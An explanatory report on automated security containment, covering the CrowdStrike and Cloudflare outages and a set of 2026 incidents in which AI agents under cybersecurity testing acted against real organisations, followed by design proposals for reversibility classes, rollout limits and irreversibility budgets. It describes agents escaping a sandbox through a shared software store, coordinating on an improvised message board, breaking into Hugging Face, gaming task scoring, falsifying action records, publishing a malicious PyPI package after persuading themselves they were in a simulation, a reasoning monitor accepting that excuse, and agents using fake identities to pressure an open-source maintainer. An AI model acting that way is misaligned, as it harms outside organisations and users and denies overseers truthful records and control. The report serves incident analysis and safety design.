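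Defender wrongly treated harmless shortcuts as dangerous macros. The damage spread because computers with automatic updates installed the new detection logic without each customer testing it first. Only customers who had set the rule to block were affected. Microsoft's *Troubleshoot attack surface reduction rules* recommends testing in Defender's audit mode, which records what a rule would have done without doing it. But a company that tested the rule this way in December would not have found the error, which arrived with the January update.

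Microsoft said it was improving its testing and deployment to make such broad effects less likely, and working to detect similar problems sooner. It was also adding checks to stop the rule from removing files outside its intended scope. These checks address the deletions most directly, because they could limit the damage even when the detection logic is wrong.

### The CrowdStrike update that crashed Windows

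CrowdStrike's Falcon software runs on customers' computers and looks for signs of an attack. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole machine. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the company sent out a small file with new patterns for Falcon to look for. Windows computers that received it began to crash.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to new patterns that required 21 pieces of information about each event, when Falcon supplied only 20. When Falcon tried to read the twenty-first, it reached memory beyond the end of the list and Windows crashed.

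The mismatch had existed since February. It caused no trouble at first because the earlier patterns accepted any value in the twenty-first position, so Falcon never had to read it. All 12 of the company's automated test cases also accepted any value there, so they didn't reveal the problem. The program that checked new files before release missed it too, because it was designed as if Falcon would supply all 21 values.

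CrowdStrike did not test the July patterns on a running copy of Falcon before releasing them. According to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), it relied on the checking program, a stress test from March and the success of four earlier sets of patterns. A trial on one ordinary Windows computer would probably have exposed the fault, because the crash came the next time Windows reported the relevant kind of event.

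The update also went to customers without a staged rollout. CrowdStrike already released new versions of Falcon itself in stages, first to its own staff and then to early adopters, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. These precautions did not apply to the pattern files, so customers on an older version still received the faulty file at once if that version was 7.11 or later.

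CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that it had affected about 8.5 million Windows devices by then (*Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage*, 2024). These were less than 1 percent of all Windows machines, but they included computers at airlines, hospitals and banks (Foley, *Four lessons Microsoft customers can learn from the CrowdStrike meltdown*, 2024).

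Withdrawing the file did not repair machines that had already crashed. Many kept restarting and crashing because Falcon loads early in Windows startup, often before a computer can download a correction. Staff had to repair many machines by hand, usually by starting each one in a recovery mode and deleting the file. If that took 15 minutes a machine, repairing 8.5 million machines would take more than two million hours.

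More than 97 percent of the usual number of Falcon installations on Windows were online by 24 July, and about 99 percent by 29 July, according to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024). These percentages include computers that never crashed, so staff had repaired less than 97 percent of the crashed ones by 24 July.

CrowdStrike has since made Falcon check how many values it has before reading one, and it now tests every new set of patterns. It releases new patterns to a small group first and then to wider ones, pausing between groups to look for problems. Customers can also choose when and where to install them. The company hired two outside firms to review the code.

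The pattern file contained hand-written rules and was separate from Falcon's machine-learning models. CrowdStrike says the file was meant to gather information on possible new techniques. It was not an emergency response to an attack, so releasing it over a day or two would have reduced customers' protection only slightly.

### The Cloudflare file that was too large

Cloudflare's bot detector uses a machine-learning model to score web requests based on a list of traits, called features. A database query rebuilt this list every five minutes, and the new file went automatically to the company's whole network. At 11:05 UTC on 18 November 2025, engineers changed the database's permissions. This gave the query access to a second copy of the same data, and it began to list features more than once.

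Cloudflare's software reserved memory for at most 200 features. When the file exceeded that limit, the software crashed instead of rejecting it, and visitors to many websites saw an error page. Cloudflare normally used about 60 features, so the number of features must have more than tripled, although the company says the file doubled in size.

Some customers were still on an older version of the software, which did not crash but gave every request a bot score of zero. Websites' rules for blocking suspected bots worked as intended, but they turned away large numbers of real visitors because the scores were wrong.

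The first customers saw errors at 11:28, and an automated test detected the problem three minutes later. Finding the cause took much longer. Only part of the database had the new permissions at first, so some of the files generated every five minutes were good and others bad. The network therefore kept recovering and failing again, and engineers suspected an attack. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's systems, happened to fail at the same time, which strengthened that suspicion.

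By 13:37 the engineers were confident that the file was responsible. They stopped the automatic updates at 14:24 and had a good file in place across the network by 14:30, though some services did not recover until 17:06. During the outage, ThousandEyes, a network monitoring company, recorded error pages that fit Cloudflare's explanation.

Many customers could not log in to change their settings during the outage because the login page used Turnstile, Cloudflare's tool for telling people from bots, which had also failed. Administrators could switch off the bot rules only if they already had a session open. Cloudflare's own access controls also slowed its engineers, according to the company's *Code Orange* (2025).

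The way the bad file spread was a separate fault from the software's response to it. Cloudflare released new software first to its employees and then to a growing share of customers, and automatically restored the old version if something broke. Configuration files such as the feature list skipped these steps and reached the network within seconds. Before Cloudflare had corrected this, a different configuration change on 5 December caused about 25 minutes of failures for 28 percent of the applications behind its network.

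Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026) says most internal configuration changes now spread gradually, and the network reverses them automatically if errors rise. If the bot detector receives a file it cannot read, it keeps using the previous one. If it has no usable previous file, it lets traffic through without the normal bot checks.

Letting traffic through suits a news site, which loses more from being offline than from a few extra bots, but is less suitable for a ticket seller if bots are buying up the seats. Cloudflare engineers also created backup ways to reach 18 key services and practised using them in April 2026.

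### Is fast containment worth the risk?

Measured evidence of what automatic containment prevents is much scarcer than evidence of these failures. *Containing Cyber Threats with Autonomous Response* (Heinemeyer, 2019) describes one attack that suggests the possible benefit. A company was running Darktrace's software in a mode that required staff to approve each response. When a computer downloaded a suspicious file, the software recommended blocking that computer's connection to one outside server. It recommended stronger steps as the attack continued, but nobody approved them in time.

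The attack lasted five days. The first computer placed a malicious file on 28 others, and at least 40 eventually showed signs of ransomware encrypting files. An automatic block at the start might have prevented all of this. If the alarm had been false, an administrator could have removed the block in minutes.

Heinemeyer works for Darktrace and chose a case that favours its product. He does not report how many harmless connections the software would have blocked at the same company if it had acted without approval. Staff also had days to respond, so a team that read its alerts could have stopped the attack without automatic containment. Better evidence would come from comparing attacks suffered and hours lost to false alarms at similar organisations with and without automatic containment.

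The CrowdStrike update disabled about as many computers as 212,500 attacks of 40 machines each. This comparison overstates the outage's relative harm, because an encrypted computer is usually worse off than a crashed one, as its files may be gone for good. The outage is not evidence against fast containment, because the update was not a containment measure. CrowdStrike could have released it slowly while Falcon kept blocking attacks on each computer just as quickly.

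The case for isolating one server within seconds is much stronger than the case for sending a new rule to millions of computers that quickly. Waiting to isolate a server can be dangerous, as the earlier figures on intruders' speed show, and a mistake puts one server at risk rather than millions. Cloudflare concluded that near-instant deployment is useful in many cases but rarely necessary.

Cloudflare's December outage was caused by an urgent change meant to protect customers before attackers could exploit a newly discovered flaw in React, a widely used tool for building websites. Testing the change on 1 percent of traffic for ten minutes would have delayed protection for the rest by ten minutes, but it would probably have spared most of the affected customers a 25-minute outage. Whether that delay was worth accepting depends on how many sites attackers could have broken into during those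 ten minutes.

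## What have AI agents done on live computer systems without approval?

An AI agent works out its own steps towards a goal, so it can take an action that nobody foresaw, whereas security software picks from a short list of responses that people chose in advance. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) each discovered that agents they were testing had acted against outside organisations' computers. Nobody had told the agents to attack those organisations, and nobody reviewed their steps beforehand.

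These agents were taking cybersecurity tests with some of their usual safeguards switched off, so the incidents are a poor guide to how often an ordinary customer's agent will do the same. The incidents are better evidence of how long people can take to notice what an agent has done, and what they can no longer undo by then.

### How OpenAI's agents got out of their test

In July 2026, OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to exploit a flaw in an assigned piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of text, called a flag, as proof. The agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, and could install programs from an internal software store but not browse the internet. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone and attack only its assigned target.

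However, all the agents shared the store, which had its own internet connection. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents in earlier training runs had already taken advantage of this. On 12 May, an agent that needed a missing file left a note in the store asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, using the store as an improvised message board. By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in the store to reach the internet.

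On 4 July, the agents' heavy activity also brought down the store itself, a service they had permission to use. Some of them had held administrator control of it since 26 June. OpenAI could repair this damage. It took the store offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the flaws it had found and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. By the next day, agents had found another way to the internet and set up a new message board.

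Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and reasoning. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the new board by 13 July. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI did not pay the investigators, but it gave them free use of its models and could remove non-public information from their report. The figures are approximate because the investigators had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

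### The warnings that people saw

OpenAI's staff had several chances to stop the agents. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed some forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the store to exchange messages and move around the network, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. After the outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of the store, but the leaders of that response still did not understand why the messages between agents mattered.

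OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The company accepts in hindsight that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

The on-call staff had the time and evidence to act, but they misjudged how serious the evidence was. The alert came on 27 June and the intrusion began on 11 July. Two weeks is a long time to make a decision in cybersecurity, so the speed of the agents does not explain this delay. OpenAI would have lost some research time by pausing the test, but it could have restarted the test at any time.

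Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into its network. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. On 19 July, an alert about unusual activity in OpenAI's network led to a new investigation, and a day later responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had come across the name of OpenAI's software store in its own investigation.

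### What the agents did at Hugging Face

On 10 July, an agent found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in public data and shared them with the other agents. Over the next three days, agents combined exposed credentials with previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's software. They ran commands on 41 of its dataset servers, obtained credentials for its internal systems and downloaded four private code repositories. Their test did not permit any of this.

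Some agents asked each other for approval. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one agent told the rest to hold while it prepared to copy a dataset, and others reasoned that they should wait for its permission. Another agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because its task did not cover them. A fellow agent then wrote "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. These exchanges offered no protection because the agents giving permission were pursuing the same goal as the agents asking for it.

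The intrusion ran over a weekend. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company detected it with the help of a language model that sorts security alerts. Staff closed the flaws, replaced the affected credentials and rebuilt the compromised machines. They found no evidence that anyone had tampered with public models or datasets. Hugging Face also changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day.

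Those repairs gave Hugging Face back control of its systems but could not make the exposed information secret again. The agents had used an account on another company's service to store data and credentials during the attack. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two OpenAI models involved, also copied a few rows of a private dataset into a public one, and nobody can be certain of deleting every copy.

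During its investigation, Hugging Face first tried to analyse its log of more than 17,000 events with other companies' commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the log contained real attack commands. It then switched to a model that anyone can download and run on their own machines, and completed in hours an analysis that would usually take days.

### Why the agents did not give up

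Many of the agents had tasks they could not complete. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 (22 percent) had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Some were impossible because the flaw an agent had to exploit did not allow the attack. OpenAI lists difficult tasks without a safe exit among the causes of the incident.

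OpenAI describes the agents as cheating by looking for solutions online. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks, but they believed that the scoring software would also check how they had obtained a flag. OpenAI's version of the software made no such check, so the break-in could not have improved their scores.

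Some agents also tried to falsify the records of their actions because they expected to be checked. Wijk and colleagues found small falsified passages in about 7 percent of the records they evaluated. This was too little to hide the attack, but falsified records are a problem for any company that plans to let agents act freely and read the logs afterwards.

### Four incidents in Anthropic's tests

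After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched the records of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases, found among 141,006 test runs, in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. Claude's task was to retrieve a flag from a fictional company's machine. The instructions did not specify which systems Claude could attack, and they wrongly stated that it had no internet access. An error in an outside contractor's test system had left the connection open.

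One model, Opus 4.7, took more than 1,800 actions against its assigned target before it found a real company with almost the same name. It recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. The model downloaded users' email addresses and, within 100 actions of finding the company, deleted a user's account. The company can restore the account only if it kept a copy.

An internal research model scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one company's application. It then concluded that the company was real and stopped.

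Anthropic found a fourth case in August, from a test run in January. An early version of Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task, but the command for doing so did not work, and it tried seven more times. It then broke into an outside party's machine, changed the settings to make access easier and read one person's private information. The run ended only when the model used up its processing allowance.

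The agent in this case tried to stop, but no person was there to let it. In a later experiment, Anthropic replayed part of the research model's run and gave it a working way to end the task without penalty. The model used this exit every time, within four turns of discovering that its target was down. This supports OpenAI's view that agents need a safe exit, although the experiment tested only one model in one situation.

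### Did the agents know the targets were real?

In July, Anthropic attributed the incidents mainly to the open internet connection and said its models had believed they were in a simulation. It revised this explanation in September after a longer analysis, and now thinks the models interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue the task and were reckless about possible harm.

During its original run, the research model treated 31 percent of the clues it examined as signs that the internet was real. When Anthropic showed the same clues one at a time to a separate copy of the model, without the task, the copy classified 66 percent that way.

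The same analysis weakened the most encouraging result from July, that the research model stopped after identifying a real company. Anthropic replayed the run many times from the point of identification, and the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5 percent of the replays. If every ten actions carried the same independent 5.5 percent chance of stopping, the model would stop within 100 actions about 43 percent of the time. Anthropic does not know whether the chances are independent, and if they are not, the model could continue indefinitely.

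Opus 4.7 responded much more to being told it lacked permission than to signs that its target was real. In replays of its attack, it engaged with the real company's system about 69 percent of the time. This rate was still about 67 percent when a registration record showed that the company was a long-established business. A notice on the system that access was forbidden cut the rate to 23 percent, and in most of those cases the model only read data and changed nothing. A stronger instruction from the operator cut it to zero. Clearly stating which systems were off limits might therefore have prevented this attack, though the result may not hold for other models.

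Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation. METR published a report on Anthropic on 5 November 2026, but it concerns the company's use of AI in its own research and is separate from the inquiry into the incidents, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

### When a person had to approve the code

Anthropic considered the case involving Claude Mythos 5 the most worrying of the four. The model published a malicious package on PyPI, a public library from which most Python programmers install software. Early in the run, it had reasoned that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation.

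No person had to approve the package before others could install it. PyPI's automated security removed it after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already downloaded and run it. One belonged to a security company that routinely installs new packages to scan them. Mythos 5 used credentials from that system to enter the company's database. Removing the package prevented new installations but did not protect the systems that had already run it.

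Dunton (2026) reports in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* that agents built on Anthropic and OpenAI models tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project during AISI's tests. They also created fake online identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept. The maintainer rejected the code.

In an open-source project of this kind, a person reviews outside contributions. The delay does little harm because users still have the existing version. The agents could not get around the reviewer by working faster, so they tried to influence the decision. The case shows that review can stop a harmful action, but one refusal is not enough to estimate how often maintainers would catch such code.

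AISI ran its cybersecurity challenges 122 times and catalogued 19 unsanctioned actions by AI agents against real people and organisations, spread over 10 runs. The institute's technical paper, as quoted by the software developer Willison (2026), describes the attempts as unsuccessful and reports no known real-world harm.

The agents' permissions differed from those in Anthropic's tests. AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, so a faulty connection was not to blame. The law firm Pinsent Masons says the institute had not explicitly told the agents what they must not do online. Approaching strangers under false names was not part of the test.

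### How long it took to find out

AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems on 28 July, three days after the activity began, and contained the incident within about an hour. OpenAI's agents accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June 2026, but OpenAI did not learn of this until August. It told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the access.

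| Incident | First action against an outside system | When people found out | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's tests | 25 July 2026 at the earliest | 28 July | Up to 3 days |
| Hugging Face, detected by the victim | 11 July 2026 | By 16 July | Up to 5 days |
| Hugging Face, traced by OpenAI to its agents | 11 July 2026 | 20 July | 9 days |
| Medicare portal | 18 June 2026 | August | 6 to 11 weeks |
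| Anthropic's first three cases | April 2026 for the earliest | 23–24 July | 12 to 16 weeks for the earliest |
| Anthropic's fourth case | January 2026 | August | 6 to 8 months |

The short delays came from monitoring live systems, while Anthropic found its cases by searching old records. It notified the organisations in its first three cases on 27 July, and the two it could reach had not noticed the intrusions. When a victim does not know about a break-in, the operator's delay also delays the victim in changing its passwords and warning its users.

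Anthropic used AI agents to search the records of 141,006 runs, which would have taken one full-time employee roughly 13 years at ten minutes per run. The agents missed the set of runs that contained the fourth case. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records. An initial scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million of them, which Claude reviewed. The wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

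### Would the usual safeguards have stopped the agents?

Companies switch off safeguards in these tests to find out what a model can do at its most capable. The versions customers use have extra protection, such as classifiers, which are programs that detect and block dangerous requests or actions. OpenAI and Anthropic both checked afterwards whether their safeguards would have helped.

OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than 100-fold when they ran with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. Its automatic reviewer, a separate model that checks an agent's actions, would also have flagged many of the dangerous steps at Hugging Face. But if one run in ten attacked infrastructure without safeguards, a 100-fold reduction would still leave ten attacks in every 10,000 runs, and OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the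 July tests.

Anthropic found that the cyber classifiers on one of its released models would have blocked all three cases it disclosed in July. The classifiers that supervise its coding agent when it works without step-by-step approval would have blocked two of them. A newer monitor, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the monitor also accepted the model's argument that it was in a simulation. The companies ran all of these tests themselves, after they knew what had gone wrong.

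Newer models also behave better but still take harmful actions. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, that model took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time. Its successor, Mythos 5.1, and another newer model, Opus 5, did so about 30 percent of the time. The two newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so they might act differently on a real network.

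Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, because customers do not normally instruct Claude to carry out a cyberattack. However, OpenAI's earliest warning sign came from an agent that nobody had asked to attack anything. On 8 May, during training, the agent had to complete a spreadsheet that relied on online files it could not open. It tried to break through the software store to reach the internet, but failed. The agent was not working for a customer, but missing files and blocked connections are also common in office work.

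## Which design choices decide whether an action can be undone?

When an AI agent or security software makes a mistake, the chance of repairing it depends mostly on what engineers decided beforehand, such as what the software saves before it acts, how many machines one command can reach, and who may delete things permanently. Careful choices can make most mistakes with files and accounts repairable, but they help much less once a car is moving.

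### Saving the earlier state

In 2025, an AI agent on a coding platform deleted a live database despite a declared freeze on changes. Ghanem (2026) notes in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* that the data was restored from a snapshot, an earlier saved copy of the system. Without it, the loss would have been permanent.

The software must save the copy before it makes the change. Waghmare and Sufi require confirmation that the copy exists before the agent acts. If the copying fails, they treat the action as if the agent had saved nothing.

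Exact restoration also requires that the agent can write the earlier state back without a person's help, and that no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Suppose an agent changes a product's price from $90 to $9. The shop's log records both prices, so the earlier state is known. But if only a manager can change the price back, the agent cannot correct the mistake. If customers have already bought the product for $9, correcting the price does not recover the money.

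An undo command can also remove the wrong change. Waghmare and Sufi tested Git, which programmers use to record successive versions of their code. When a colleague had recorded a change after the agent's, the documented undo command removed the colleague's entry from the history and left the agent's in place. In their tests with text files, a safer method compared the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file, then removed the agent's edit while keeping later edits to other paragraphs. If a later edit affected the same line as the agent's, the method left the file for a person to sort out.

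Engineers can also save an agent's memory. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's working context and computer environment to an earlier checkpoint, and keeps a record of the failed attempt so that the agent can try something else. *ChronoMem* (2026) restores an agent's long-term memory but does not try to undo effects on outside services. An agent restored this way could lose its record of sending an invoice and send it again. To prevent this, the company needs a list of completed outside actions that the rollback does not erase.

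### Limiting how long a mistake lasts and how far it spreads

A block that expires unless renewed keeps a mistake from lasting until someone notices it. If security software wrongly blocks a supplier's internet address at 6 pm on Friday and nobody looks until 9 am on Monday, the supplier is cut off for 63 hours. With a one-hour expiry, the block ends at 7 pm unless the software detects new evidence of an attack. Ghanem would let software impose such blocks without approval if staff check a sample afterwards.

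A block that expires after an hour works better against a burst of hostile traffic than for an infected server, which will still be infected when the block ends. A patient attacker can also wait for it to expire.

A staged rollout prevents one bad update from breaking every machine, as the faulty files from CrowdStrike and Cloudflare came close to doing. The system can halt a release automatically only if it detects that something is wrong. A crashed computer cannot report its crash, so the system should count a machine that stops responding as a failure.

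The size of the first group limits what a successful trial can show. If an update runs without trouble on 1,000 machines, the company can be 95 percent confident that it will break fewer than about 0.3 percent of similar machines. Across a million machines, that could still mean 3,000 failures, so the release should widen in several steps. A fault that appears only at the end of the month will go undetected in every step that finishes sooner.

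Security software also makes decisions that no engineer has scheduled, such as isolating servers. Capping how many machines it can act on without approval limits the damage from a mistake. With a cap of ten servers an hour, a false alarm that matches all 400 servers disconnects only ten in the first hour. But if ransomware is attacking 40 servers, the same cap leaves 30 exposed while the software waits for approval. The cap can be higher for office laptops, whose users can manage without them for an hour, than for servers that run a hospital.

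Podala Narasimha (2026), in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, proposes similar limits for agents that manage programs across many servers. An agent could make only a set number of changes in a given period and would have to hand the problem to a person after repeated failed repairs. This would stop an agent from repeatedly restarting a program when the fault is in the database it uses. Podala Narasimha does not measure how well the limits work.

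### Keeping a way back open

During Cloudflare's outage, many customers could not switch off the failing feature because they could not log in. A recovery route avoids this problem if it has its own login and network connection. Backups need the same separation, because if one password can delete both a server and its backups, a single theft or mistake by an agent can destroy both.

Staff should also test the method for undoing an action before they need it. Ghanem would let software isolate a working server without a person's approval only if the company has tested an automatic way to restore it.

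A separate permission for deletion prevents an agent with ordinary editing rights from destroying data. Podala Narasimha would require approval for every deletion on development and test systems, and would block agents from deleting anything on live systems, though an agent could still propose a deletion for a person to review. The server that receives the command would enforce these rules, so they would hold even if an attacker had taken control of the agent.

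The permission must cover every command that has the same effect as deletion. Podala Narasimha's rules also forbid agents from reducing the number of running copies of a program to zero, which would stop the service without deleting anything. For the same reason, an agent that may not delete a file should not be able to overwrite it with a blank page.

### Choosing the default state

Designers must also decide what a system does when it loses contact with human operators or no longer has enough information to continue. Cruise's software pulled the car over by default after some collisions, which was wrong when a person was under the car.

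*The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes safe states for military drones whose operators are losing control of them, such as returning to base, holding position or powering down. Powering down is sensible on the ground, but a drone that powers down in the air will fall on whatever is below.

Sahoo also proposes a less drastic default, in which a drone that misses a scheduled check-in may take only reversible actions until contact resumes. An office agent following the same rule could keep reading and drafting while it waits, but could not send or delete anything. Sahoo warns that an enemy could exploit such defaults by feeding drones false data to force them into a restricted mode.

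### Five classes of reversibility

To apply these precautions consistently, a company has to know which actions are reversible. Waghmare and Sufi sort actions into five classes.

| Class | What recovery takes | Example | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0: no effect | Nothing | Reading a file | Act |
| R1: restorable | The agent restores a recorded state, and no outsider has seen the change | Editing a private file after saving a copy | Act, then tell someone |
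| R2: compensable | A further step reaches an acceptable state at a limited, known cost | Making a booking with a fixed cancellation fee | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget |
| R3: hard to recover | A person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Disabling an account | Ask every time |
| R4: irreversible | Nothing can recall or compensate for the effect | Emailing a confidential document to an outsider | Never act without permission |

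An action with several effects belongs in the class of its least recoverable effect, and an action the software does not recognise counts as R4. The classes do not always match how hard recovery is in practice. For example, an administrator can re-enable an account in minutes, but the scheme puts every change to access rights in R3.

In *Revisable by Design*, Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) sort actions into four classes: those that change nothing, those that can be exactly reversed, those that can be compensated for, and those that are irreversible. They count creating a file as exactly reversible because the agent can delete it. Waghmare and Sufi would also ask whether an outsider had already opened the file.

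Zhai and colleagues argue that making a model more capable cannot make an action it has already taken easier to undo. For example, even a very capable model cannot recall a delivered email. Designers can make undoing easier only by changing the tools or delaying irreversible steps. The formal proof follows almost directly from the definitions, but the practical advice is sound.

Other researchers have built systems that handle an action according to how reversible it is. *POLAR* (2026) searches for a series of steps that would reverse a proposed action and scores the action from zero to one. An effect on an outside system scores zero. *CASEL* (2026) allows trial runs for reversible changes and human approval for compensable and irreversible ones. It lets the system act directly in every class, so it also needs a sound estimate of the risk.

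### How the five classes performed in tests

Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools that agents can use to work with files, databases, websites and other services. They put 115 (21.5 percent) in R4. Most of the others only read information. Among the 203 tools that can change something, 57 percent were in R4. These figures count tools, not how often agents use them.

The researchers then replayed 2,158 recorded agent runs to see when their software would have required approval. In 949 of the runs, a test attacker had planted malicious instructions. The attack succeeded in 47 runs, and the researchers could identify the responsible action in 29 of them. Their software would have required approval before all 29 actions. A simpler rule, which let agents read freely but required approval before they changed anything, would have required it before 18.

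All 11 extra catches depended on how the software treated requests for web pages. An agent can leak stolen data by including it in the address it requests, so once an agent had read any data, the software treated a page request as R4 unless the operator had approved the destination. When the researchers counted these requests as ordinary reading, the software caught 18 actions, the same number as the simpler rule.

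The improvement therefore came from tracking where data could go. The distinctions between R2, R3 and R4 did not contribute, because the software asked for approval in all three classes.

The classes did not reduce interruptions either. There were 1,904 approval requests in the 1,209 harmless runs, nine more than under the simpler rule. Of the 770 harmless runs in which the agent had completed its task, only 119 would have finished without a request. Saving a copy before editing would have removed one request, because only one edit in the harmless runs met the conditions for it.

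The class labels are also drafts. Sufi reviewed 150 of the tools, mostly by approving an AI system's suggestions in batches, and rated 148. Only 75 ratings (50.7 percent) matched the original label, and most of the others put the tool in a less recoverable class. Disagreement was greatest for R1, the class whose suggested rule lets an agent act before telling anyone. The review confirmed one of the 31 tools originally labeled R1.

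No independent raters checked the labels, so the review does not establish which ones are correct. The recorded runs came from one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. No person received the approval requests, so the test did not measure how many of the 29 harmful actions a reviewer would have refused.

### Five criteria for letting software act alone

Reversibility does not settle whether software should act alone, because a mistake that someone can undo may still do serious harm first. Ghanem calls reversibility the most important criterion and combines it with four others:

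- Consequence is the severity of the harm if the action is wrong.
- Reversibility is whether someone can undo the action, and how quickly.
- Time-criticality compares the decision window with the review time.
- Verifiability is whether an independent check can catch a mistake.
- Adversarial exposure is whether an attacker can influence the information behind the action, or whether the action changes the defence system itself.

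Under Ghanem's rules, software may act without supervision if its actions are easy to undo and check, do little harm and give an attacker little to exploit. Removing duplicate alerts is one such action. When there is no time for approval, software may act within limits that a person has set, as long as the action is reversible or an independent check is available. If there is time, a person must approve any action that is hard to undo or could do serious harm.

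A second AI model used to review an agent's changes may miss the same mistakes the agent makes. Suppose an agent makes 100 changes, ten of them harmful, and the reviewing model usually misses 20 percent of harmful changes. Two harmful changes should then get through. If both models tend to make the same mistakes, the reviewer might miss 60 percent of this agent's harmful changes, and six would get through. Anthropic's monitor failed in a similar way when it accepted Mythos 5's argument that the model was in a simulation. Ghanem recommends measuring this overlap instead of assuming that models from different companies make different mistakes.

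Ghanem has not tested the criteria in practice. Each organisation decides for itself what counts as high or low, so two companies could apply the same criteria and give their software very different powers.

### Budgets for irreversible actions

Many small actions can add up to a serious loss even if each is acceptable alone. An irreversibility budget limits the total loss a system can cause before a person must renew its permission to act.

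Sahoo gives each action a score from 0 (fully reversible) to 1 (fully irreversible). The system adds up the scores and pauses when the total reaches its budget. In Sahoo's example, eight drones have a budget of 5 each, but the group has a budget of 25. If every drone uses 3.2, the group's total is 25.6, which exceeds its budget even though each drone is within its own.

A total like this needs a separate rule for the most serious actions. Sahoo scores authorising a weapon's release at 1, so the budget alone would let a drone authorise five releases before it had to pause. The pause also comes after the total reaches the limit, so the last action can push the total past it. Sahoo has not tested the scheme or calibrated the scores.

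*The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) describes a simulated company whose 50 AI agents buy supplies. Each agent may place orders of up to $50,000, and the company can tolerate $250,000 of potential losses in a day. When a warning of rising prices made many agents buy at once, they exceeded the company's limit by a factor of 2.4 on average, although every order was within its agent's limit. With 1,000 agents, the factor was 48.

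The shared budget prevented this by charging for each order before it went through. The charge was 52 percent of the order's value, a cautious estimate of what the company could not recover if it cancelled. The budget therefore allowed about $480,000 of orders. In 300 simulated runs, losses never exceeded the company's limit. When reporting was delayed, an automatic cut-off that waited for losses to appear let them reach 2.2 times the limit before it stopped the agents.

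During the rush to buy, the budget let through only 14 percent of the orders. Actual losses averaged about half the limit, so the company could have afforded some of the orders that the budget blocked. The budget also relies on correct charges. If someone labels a binding contract as refundable, the system will charge too little for it and allow too many such contracts. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler consider how to set these charges the main unsolved problem.

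### Removing an unused account

Suppose a company asks an agent to remove an account that nobody has used for 60 days. The agent does not know that a program uses the account every three months to send tax figures.

If the agent deletes the account immediately, the program will fail about a month later. An administrator can create a new account with the same name, but many systems identify accounts by a hidden number, so the new account does not inherit the old permissions and staff must work out what the old one could access. Any files in the old account that nobody had backed up are lost.

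In a safer procedure, the agent saves a list of the account's permissions and then disables the account. The company waits 30 days. If the account turns out to be in use, an administrator re-enables it with its permissions and files intact. The interruption may still have caused a late tax filing, but that harm can usually be compensated.

In this case, a 30-day hold is about one day too short, because the program last ran 60 days ago and will run again in about 31 days. A 30-day hold reveals any daily or weekly use and nearly all monthly use. If the hold starts at a random time, it will reveal only about a third of quarterly uses and 8 percent of yearly ones. The agent should check for scheduled programs first, or the company should extend the hold to just over three months.

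If the system deletes the account automatically when the hold ends, nobody has to confirm that the account is unused. A safer default is to keep the account disabled until someone with a separate permission approves the deletion. That person can check whether anyone has tried to use the account since the agent disabled it.

The procedure also limits the damage from a false request. If an attacker tricks the agent into removing a colleague's account, the colleague will probably complain the same day and get it back. If the account belongs to a real intruder, disabling it blocks new logins as quickly as deletion would and preserves evidence. In both cases, an administrator must also end any open session.

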